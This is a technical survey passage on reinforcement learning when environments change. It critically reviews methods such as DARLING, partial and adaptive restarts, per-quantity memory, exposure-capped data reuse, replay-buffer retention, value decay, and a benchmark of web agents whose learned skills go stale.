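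Some of the rates can be reached without MASTER. Wei and Luo credit Auer and co-authors with an earlier bound of order $\sqrt{LT}$ for bandits that does not require knowing L. They also note that Cheung and co-authors reached $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for linear bandits by another method when V is known. MASTER's results matter most for episodic MDPs with an unknown number of changes, where earlier guarantees were weaker.

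### DARLING

DARLING is a detection method for episodic MDPs with sudden changes. Between restarts, it can run any learner designed for fixed environments. At regular intervals it inserts a probing episode, in which it chooses every action at random and uses the results only to detect changes.

For each combination of state, action and step, DARLING keeps one record of the rewards and one record for each possible next state, with a 1 each time the episode went there and a 0 each time it did not. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, that makes 4,400 records. If a detector finds a change in any of them, DARLING resets the learner and deletes all the records.

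With a suitable learner, the regret over K episodes is of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3LK},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The paper proves a lower bound of the same order for every learner. The proof follows the bandit argument for L jumps, with hard MDPs adapted from those of Domingues and colleagues for step-dependent probabilities. In these MDPs, one combination of state, action and step gives a slightly better chance of reaching a good state than all the others. MASTER's stated bound for the same problem is larger by a factor of H, even if its proof is sound. For linear MDPs, DARLING's upper bound and the lower bound are both of order $d\sqrt{H^3LK}$.

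The upper bounds require two assumptions. The first is that random actions reach every state at every step with at least some fixed probability q. This presumably covers only the states that can occur at each step, because every episode begins in a single state and the condition would otherwise fail at the first step. The second is that the changes are far enough apart for the detectors to collect the observations they need, and the required distance grows in proportion to 1/q. For linear MDPs, which can have infinitely many states, random actions need to reach only d suitable state-action pairs at each step. DARLING finds these pairs by acting at random for a while after each restart. Gerogiannis and colleagues name both assumptions as limits of the theory.

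DARLING was tested on ten simulated environments, with 50,000 episodes each and up to 659 changes on average. It collected more reward than every competitor in every setting, including under drift, although almost all the tests violated the assumptions.

It is unclear how much of this lead came from detection. If log² again means the square of the natural logarithm, the theorem's schedule gives only 19 probing episodes in 50,000 for an MDP with ten states, four actions and ten steps, before any restart. Each combination of state, action and step then averages about half an observation. The detector used in the experiments needs at least 14 observations of a combination to raise an alarm, even for a reward that jumps from always 0 to always 1. Larger MDPs have more probing episodes but spread them over more combinations, so only states that random actions reach in most episodes, such as the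 start state, could trigger an alarm. The competitors were MASTER and earlier methods with restarts or discounting. Running DARLING's underlying learner without a detector would show how much the restarts contributed.

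## Experiments: what is lost when old data are thrown away

DARLING deletes all its records after every alarm, even if only one turn has changed. The worst-case proofs do not account for what this loses. In the environments that Mao and colleagues built for their lower bound, nothing learned before a change is useful after it, so deleting it does no harm. Many real environments change only partly, or later change back. Experiments can measure what a learner loses in these environments by discarding its data, and the loss depends on how much of the old data is still accurate.

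### Restarts that delete less

Mao and colleagues' RestartQ-UCB stores an estimate of the total reward still to come for each state, action and step. Each scheduled restart resets all these estimates to the highest possible total, which is 5 at the start of a five-step episode with rewards of up to 1. The learner then has to try every action again, often many times, before its estimates for bad actions fall below those for good ones. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tests three ways to delete less of this information.

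A partial restart raises each value only by the most that its true counterpart can have changed. If the rewards can have changed by $V_r$ in total and the transition probabilities by $V_p$, that is at most

$$V_r + \tfrac12 V_p\, v_{max},$$

where $v_{max}$ is the highest total reward available from any later step. With both totals at 0.1 and $v_{max}$ at 4, the formula gives 0.3, so an estimate of 0.4 rises to 0.7 instead of 5. The learner needs to know $V_r$ and $V_p$, and a cautious overestimate brings it back close to a full restart.

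An adaptive restart happens only when the learner expects to gain from it. The learner compares its recent reward with its reward when it was first learning and its reward at its best. Suppose it earned 20 in its first 100 episodes, 80 in its best 100 and 50 in the latest 100. With n hundreds of episodes left, it can expect to earn 50n by carrying on or 20 + 80(n − 1) by restarting. Restarting is better if n is above 2, so the learner restarts only if more than 200 episodes remain.

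A selective restart adjusts only some of the values. When the learner's estimate at one place jumps by at least the amount in the formula above, it changes the values of the state-action pairs that lead there and leaves the rest alone. (This is the rule in the paper's pseudocode. The text has the inequality the other way round.)

The tests used two small environments with five actions and five-step episodes, and ran five times in each. One environment is a pair of combination locks. The learner's first action takes it to one of the locks, where it must choose the right action at every step to collect a final reward, which is 1 at one lock and 0.25 at the other. In the version with abrupt changes, the two rewards swap every 1,001 episodes but the combinations stay the same. After a swap, a learner that remembered both combinations would only have to find out which lock now has the larger reward.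 If it has forgotten them, it must find them again, and random guessing gets five actions in a row right only once in 3,125 episodes.

In this environment, adaptive and partial restarts together cut dynamic regret by 45% compared with full scheduled restarts, and selective restarts cut it by 91%. In the other environment, where rewards and transitions move from one random configuration towards another, the same combination of adaptive and partial restarts cut regret by 74%. Much of that gain comes from avoiding the schedule's frequent restarts. With the paper's settings, the schedule divides the 10,000 episodes into about 26 learning periods, but the transition probabilities can change only enough in total for roughly one complete changeover, so the scheduled learner kept relearning an environment that had hardly changed since the last restart.

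The cause of the 91% is less certain. The selective restarts ran on RandomizedQ, a different learner that updates its values more often than RestartQ-UCB, and the paper does not test RandomizedQ without the restarts. Its regret also began to grow after some thousands of episodes. The experimenters tuned RestartQ-UCB for these environments, so it was a fair baseline. It did best with a confidence bonus of zero, which Mao and colleagues' proof does not cover.

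A learner with near-optimal worst-case regret can therefore have eleven times the regret of a rival in a particular environment. In the experiments, the learner's reward drops from 1 to 0.25 when the locks swap, and this drop triggers an adaptive restart. The experiments don't test what happens when a neglected action gets better instead. In that case the learner's reward stays the same and the learner may never restart, so its regret can be linear in T. The paper acknowledges that adaptive restarts can do worse than scheduled ones in some environments, and suggests combining the two.

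### A separate history for each reward and each turn

A restart, even a partial one, treats every part of the environment as equally likely to have changed. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) instead lets the learner choose how far back to look separately for each mean reward and for the transition probabilities of each state-action pair. The paper assumes that the environment stays fixed for a period of n observations and then changes at a known moment. At most a fraction ε of the mean rewards, and at most a fraction ε of the individual transition probabilities, can differ from one period to the next.

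For each quantity, the learner starts with the data of the current period and adds earlier periods one at a time, the most recent first. After each addition, it computes a confidence interval from all the data so far. It keeps the longest history for which all the intervals still have a value in common. Suppose a mean reward has been 0.2 for three periods and was −0.8 before that. Suppose also that each period brings 100 observations and that the interval extends 0.3 to each side after 100 observations. Without chance errors, the learner would compute the following.

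| Periods included | Average | Interval | Values in all intervals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current one | 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| Last 2 | 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.41 | −0.01 to 0.41 |
| Last 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Last 4 | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Last 5 | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.07 | None |

The learner keeps four periods, which is one too many. Its estimate is the middle of the remaining range, about 0.06, so the error is 0.14. A plain average of the same four periods would be off by 0.25. Keeping the extra period can do only limited harm, because the estimate must stay inside the interval from the three clean periods. The guarantee therefore doesn't require changes to be large enough to detect, as DARLING's does.

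Maity and colleagues prove that if the learner keeps summaries of about 1/ε past periods, its long-run average loss is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, ignoring logarithms and the size of the environment. A learner that started over every period would have a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$, so for ε = 0.005 the bound implies a reduction in loss of up to a factor of 14.

The experiments used an environment with 50 states and 4 actions and averaged results over 50 runs. They compared the method, which keeps a separate history for each quantity, with three other learners. One used only data from the current period, another pooled all past data, and the third used one common window for the whole environment, set to the shortest history any quantity needed. The method with separate histories had the lowest loss by the end. Over the last 40 periods, its loss was 28% below that of the common window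 when four rewards and four sets of transition probabilities changed each time, and 65% below when only one of each changed. The loss of the learner that pooled all data kept rising as stale data accumulated.

The proof must cover a much worse case than the experiment tested. With ε = 0.02, 200 of the 10,000 transition probabilities can change at once, affecting up to 100 of the 200 state-action pairs. The experiment changed four pairs. It also drew all its changes from a fixed fifth of the pairs, so most of the old data stayed valid for the whole run, which favours separate histories.

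Both the proof and the experiment leave out exploration. Observations come at random from all state-action pairs, regardless of the learner's policy, so the learner always receives data on an improvement in a road it has stopped using.

### When old conditions return

Data from before a change can become valid again. For instance, roadworks that come and go may switch the delay on a bridge between the same two values all year. In their paper on data reuse, Gafni and colleagues consider a mean that jumps L times but takes only M distinct values. They define regret as the sum of absolute prediction errors.

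Over T rounds with L changes, a learner that starts afresh at every change has errors that add up to order $\sigma\sqrt{(L+1)T}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If it knew which of the M possible values was in force, it could pool all the stretches with that value. Each value would then get about T/M observations, and the errors would add up to order $\sigma\sqrt{MT}$. For a million rounds, 999 changes, four values and σ = 1, the two expressions are about 31,600 and 2,000.

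Their algorithm, Exposure-Capped Reuse (ECR), is designed to reach the lower figure with only σ given in advance. A detector like the one in ATC cuts the data into blocks. In each round, the learner compares the current block's average with that of every stored block, and pools the blocks whose difference from the current one could be due to noise.

The stored blocks are contaminated because the detector misses short changes and flags longer ones late. Suppose 20 of the 100 observations in a block come from a stretch where the mean was 2 higher. The block's average is then 0.4 too high. If the learner pools the block with 900 clean observations, the prediction is off by 0.04, but this error has the same sign in every round, so it never averages out. Over 10,000 rounds with a pool of that size, it adds 400 to the regret.

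ECR therefore limits how much each block can contribute over time. Each time the learner uses a block, it adds 1 divided by the current pool size to that block's running total, and it stops using the block once the total reaches 4. In the example, this happens after 4,000 rounds, when the block has contributed 160. Newer blocks with the same value then replace it. Gafni and colleagues construct a case in which the algorithm without this cap has regret of at least order $T^{5/8}$, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas perfect reuse would give $\sqrt T$.

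With the cap, and with the noise and the gaps between the values held fixed, ECR's regret is of order $\sqrt{MT}$ up to logarithmic factors if the number of changes is at most about $\sqrt T$. No learner can do without that condition. Gafni and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is at least of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{\sigma^2}{g}\,L\ln\frac TL,\;\; \sigma\sqrt{MT}\right\},$$

where g is the smallest gap between two of the values. The first expression is the price of noticing the changes, which a learner pays even if it remembers every value perfectly. In the example with 999 changes it is about 6,900 for g = 1, more than three times the 2,000 for perfect reuse, and about 1,150 for g = 6.

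The simulations used four values spaced 6σ apart, so changes were easy to notice. Over horizons from 4,096 to about a million rounds, with 60 to 80 runs each, regret grew like $T^{0.54}$ for ECR, $T^{0.73}$ for the same algorithm without reuse, and $T^{0.49}$ for a learner that was told which value applied. These exponents are close to the predicted 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2. However, the simulated algorithm's test for matching blocks was much stricter than the theorem's version, with a threshold about eleven times lower. Gafni and colleagues chose this threshold in pilot runs because it worked better at these horizons.

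Another simulation used the theorem's thresholds and added short jumps in the first 480 rounds, and the detector missed at least 98.9% of them. Compared with unlimited reuse, the cap lowered regret by 241 when 40% of the early observations were mislabelled and raised it by 14 when the early data were clean. A learner that cannot tell how clean its records are therefore risks little extra regret by using the cap.

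The test on real measurements used a year of readings that other researchers had recorded from an electronic nose, an array of 62 gas sensors. The learner had to track the concentration of diacetyl, a compound that smells of butter, as it changed between 0, 0.1 and 1 part per million. Gafni and colleagues fitted the conversion from sensor readings to concentrations on the first eight days, tuned the algorithms on the next eight and tested them on 21 further days. They shuffled the order of the three levels within each day and varied how long each lasted, which gave 62 changes in 4,555 rounds.

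| Method | Mean absolute error, parts per million |
|---|---|
| ECR | 0.091 |
| Average that discounts old data | 0.112 |
| Fresh start after each alarm | 0.117 |
| CONDOR, which weights stored models by past accuracy | 0.1185 |

These figures are averages over 500 random schedules. Reuse cut the error by 22% compared with fresh starts. On noise from the server data used to test ATC, it cut regret by 17%. In both tests the experimenters made conditions recur, so the results show how well ECR exploits returning conditions but not how often conditions return in practice. In another simulation, the benefit shrank as the loss moved from absolute towards squared error, which puts more weight on the large errors just after a change.

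### What to keep in a replay buffer

Many learners that use neural networks train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they sample again and again. After a change, the buffer is a mixture of old and new data like a pooled average. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first work out the best mixture for a single number. With $n_0$ old observations, n new ones, noise of standard deviation σ and a change of size c, the weight on the old average that minimises the expected squared error is

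$$\frac{\sigma^2/n}{c^2+\sigma^2/n_0+\sigma^2/n}.$$

The next table applies this to 1,000 old observations and 100 new ones, with σ = 1.

| Change c | Best weight on old data | Squared error, all data pooled | Squared error, new data only | Squared error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.0009 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.0092 | 0.0100 | 0.0052 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.0753 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 |
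| 1 | 0.01 | 0.8274 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |

Pooling always gives the old data a weight of 0.91. It beats discarding them only while c is below $\sigma\sqrt{1/n_0+1/n}$, which is 0.105 here. A detector divides by this same quantity to measure the evidence for a change, so pooling becomes worse than discarding once that evidence reaches 1, far below ATC's threshold. The best weight depends on c, which the learner does not know, and Cheung and Lyu's impossibility result rules out a safe gain from old data without at least an upper bound on c.

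Yang and colleagues then ran experiments with DreamerV3, which trains a neural network to predict the consequences of its actions and plans with the predictions. The algorithm controlled a simulated two-legged walker. One version trained on everything in the buffer, another on the newest 10,000 transitions, and a third on a store designed to preserve a wide range of past experience. They ran each condition five times, starting the versions from the same saved network. The table gives the average return after the change.

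| Change | All data | Newest 10,000 | Wide-ranging store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors lose half their strength for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor fails for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

After a permanent change, stale data reduced the learner's return by nearly half compared with using the window. The window reduced return by about 40% when the old conditions kept coming back and by 21% when nothing changed. The wide-ranging store did best in the three rows with a change, though it lost 13% in the last row.

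The size of the change also mattered, as the formula predicts. The window hurt when the motors lost 10%, 30% or 40% of their strength and helped when they lost 50%. The formula would have put the crossover much lower. If a buffer holds 40,000 transitions, half of them stale, and the newest 10,000 are all fresh, the window is better for any change above 0.017σ. The two scales are not directly comparable, because nobody knows what σ corresponds to a walker's motors. But 10,000 observations are nearly as good as 40,000 for estimating a single average, whereas the walker lost a fifth of its return when it had only the newest 10,000. Fitting a neural network and a policy takes far more data than estimating one mean, and the network also benefits from varied data, so the theorems about tabular learners understate the harm of forgetting here.

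A separate set of runs tested why the window worked. After the permanent loss of strength, a random sample of 10,000 transitions from the whole history gave a return of 128, worse than both the full buffer (220) and the window (288). The benefit therefore came from the data being recent. Emptying the buffer once, at the moment of the change, did better still, with a return of 425. This fits the theory, in which a permanent window's short memory continues to reduce performance long after a single change. When conditions alternated, however, emptying the buffer once gave 312, less than the 487 from keeping everything.

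Forgetting hurt more consistently than it helped. With a simulated cheetah in place of the walker, the window raised return by 184 after a motor failure and lowered it by 126 under recurring changes. With another algorithm, TD-MPC2, the window lowered return by 123 under recurring changes but raised it by only 8 after a motor failure, with a standard error of 15. TD-MPC2 still had a return of about 800 after the failure, so it had little to regain by discarding stale data.

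Yang and colleagues also tried to choose automatically between the window and keeping all the data, based on how the walker's joints responded to its actions. Their rule picks the window if the estimated change is large and most of the old data are from before it. It chose the better strategy in 19 of 24 recorded runs. Always keeping all the data could have matched that score, because the window was better in all five runs with a permanent 50% loss, and those may have been the only runs where it was. In those five runs, the detector always found the change within one episode, but the rule still wrongly kept the old data in two of them.

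### Letting learned values fade

Emptying the replay buffer still leaves old experience in the network's weights. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) removes it gradually. At each training step, the learner picks random states, including ones it has not visited for a long time, and pulls their estimated values slightly towards a fixed baseline. The method needs no schedule and no signal that the environment has changed. Ordinary learning restores the values of visited states, while the values of other states drift to the baseline.

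Their analysis asks how fast the values should fade. Let q be the share of the old value that remains after some time without a visit. The error is then at most

$$(1-q)\,\big|\text{baseline}-\text{true value}\big| + q\,\big(\text{old error}+\text{possible drift}\big).$$

This bound is linear in q, so it is smallest at one of the ends, and the learner should either forget completely or not at all. Suppose an estimate was exactly right when the learner last visited the state, the true value can drift by 0.01 per step and is now 8, and the baseline is 0. Forgetting gives the smaller bound once the possible drift exceeds 8, after 800 steps.

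The formula of Yang and colleagues, in contrast, usually recommends a weight between the extremes. The results differ because averaging old and new data cancels some of the noise in both, which makes a mixture better than either. A baseline contains no data, so mixing it in cancels no noise, and the bound adds the possible errors. In practice the learner doesn't know which end of the line is lower, so Störck and colleagues compromise with a slow fade.

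They added the fade to two standard algorithms that learn from replay buffers, DQN and SAC, and tested it in six changing environments with ten runs each. In one, a car has to climb out of a valley while its engine gets weaker. In another, the learner has to pick up one of two boxes, and the correct box switches without any visible sign. The fade improved on the base algorithm in all six. It also beat a version that periodically reset the network's weights but kept the buffer.

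PPO, which trains only on fresh data and so has no buffer to go stale, performed closest to the fade. PPO had the highest average return in three environments and the fade in two. Across all six, the fade had an average rank of 2.0 and PPO 2.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. PPO failed to learn the task with the boxes, where the fade did best.

Some of the gain probably has nothing to do with stale data. Störck and colleagues repeated the experiments in environments that did not change, and the fade still improved on the base algorithm in all but one. A likely reason is that the fade encourages exploration. In the task with the car, every step gives a reward of −1, so a baseline of 0 is higher than any true value. Fading toward it raises the estimates for states the car has not visited lately, and the learner returns to them, much as it would with a confidence bonus.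 The same mechanism solved hard exploration tasks in fixed environments when the baseline was deliberately high. Separating the two effects would require comparing the fade with an equally strong exploration bonus that leaves the old values alone.

The method also needs a way to generate plausible states at random, which is easy for a robot's joint angles but hard for camera images.

### Web agents with out-of-date skills

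Web agents are programs that use a language model to operate websites through a browser. Some turn successful attempts into skills, which are reusable procedures such as a short piece of code that searches a shop for a product. A skill reflects how a website worked when the agent learned it, but the site can change afterwards. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) measures how such changes affect skills.

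The benchmark has 355 tasks on three self-hosted systems: GitLab for managing code, Magento for running an online shop and WordPress for publishing. Each agent learns its skills on one version of a site, then attempts the same tasks under three kinds of change. A contextual shift replaces the site with another version or theme, a perceptual shift alters the layout and the labels that identify buttons, and an execution shift inserts pop-up windows that block clicks. The goals, objects and test for success stay the same, so the agent's knowledge of what to do is still valid and only some details of how to do it go stale.

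Chen and colleagues tested four skill-learning methods with three 2025 language models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The next table pools results from the original and changed versions of the sites.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Skill calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 41.0% | 8.5 | 9.8% |
| Altered layout and labels | 35.2% | 9.4 | 16.7% |
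| Blocking pop-ups | 18.7% | 12.0 | 27.6% |

Stronger agents would probably complete more tasks, so the differences between the rows matter more than the completion rates themselves. Comparing site versions gives similar results. ASI, a method that stores skills as Python programs, completed 53.7% of tasks on the original version and 41.8% on the new one.

Stale skills can explain only part of these falls, because the agents rarely used their skills. ASI made about 18 skill calls per 100 tasks on the original version and 10 on the new one, and fewer than two of those calls failed on either version, yet its success rate fell by 12 points. Most of the loss must have had other causes. For example, the agent may have stopped calling skills that would have helped, or the new pages may have been harder for the language model to use, since pop-ups would hinder even an agent without skills.

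Chen and colleagues also tested a way to keep old skills without always relying on them. Before each step, their method lists two possible actions, which may include a skill, checks both against the current page and has the language model choose between them. It doesn't change the skill library. Average success across the six conditions rose from 37.9% to 41.3%, and the agent used its skills more than twice as often. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 33.2%, came on the original sites with pop-ups. In a test on the shop alone, the full method completed 39.2% of tasks. When the researchers replaced the language model's choice with a random one between the same two actions, success fell to 8.1%, so the comparison mattered.

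The paper supports the method with a theorem about an idealised learner, which estimates rewards and transition probabilities from a sliding window and stays close to the preferences that its old skills suggest. If the window length suits the total variation V, the learner's regret over K episodes is of order $K^{2/3}(V+1)^{1/3}$, ignoring other factors. This is the usual rate for sliding-window methods, but the theorem does not cover the method in the experiments, which estimates no probabilities and has no window. The theorem also measures regret against a comparator that is penalised for departing from the old preferences. If the old skills are bad, the comparator does badly too, so a learner that follows them can have low regret while completing few tasks.
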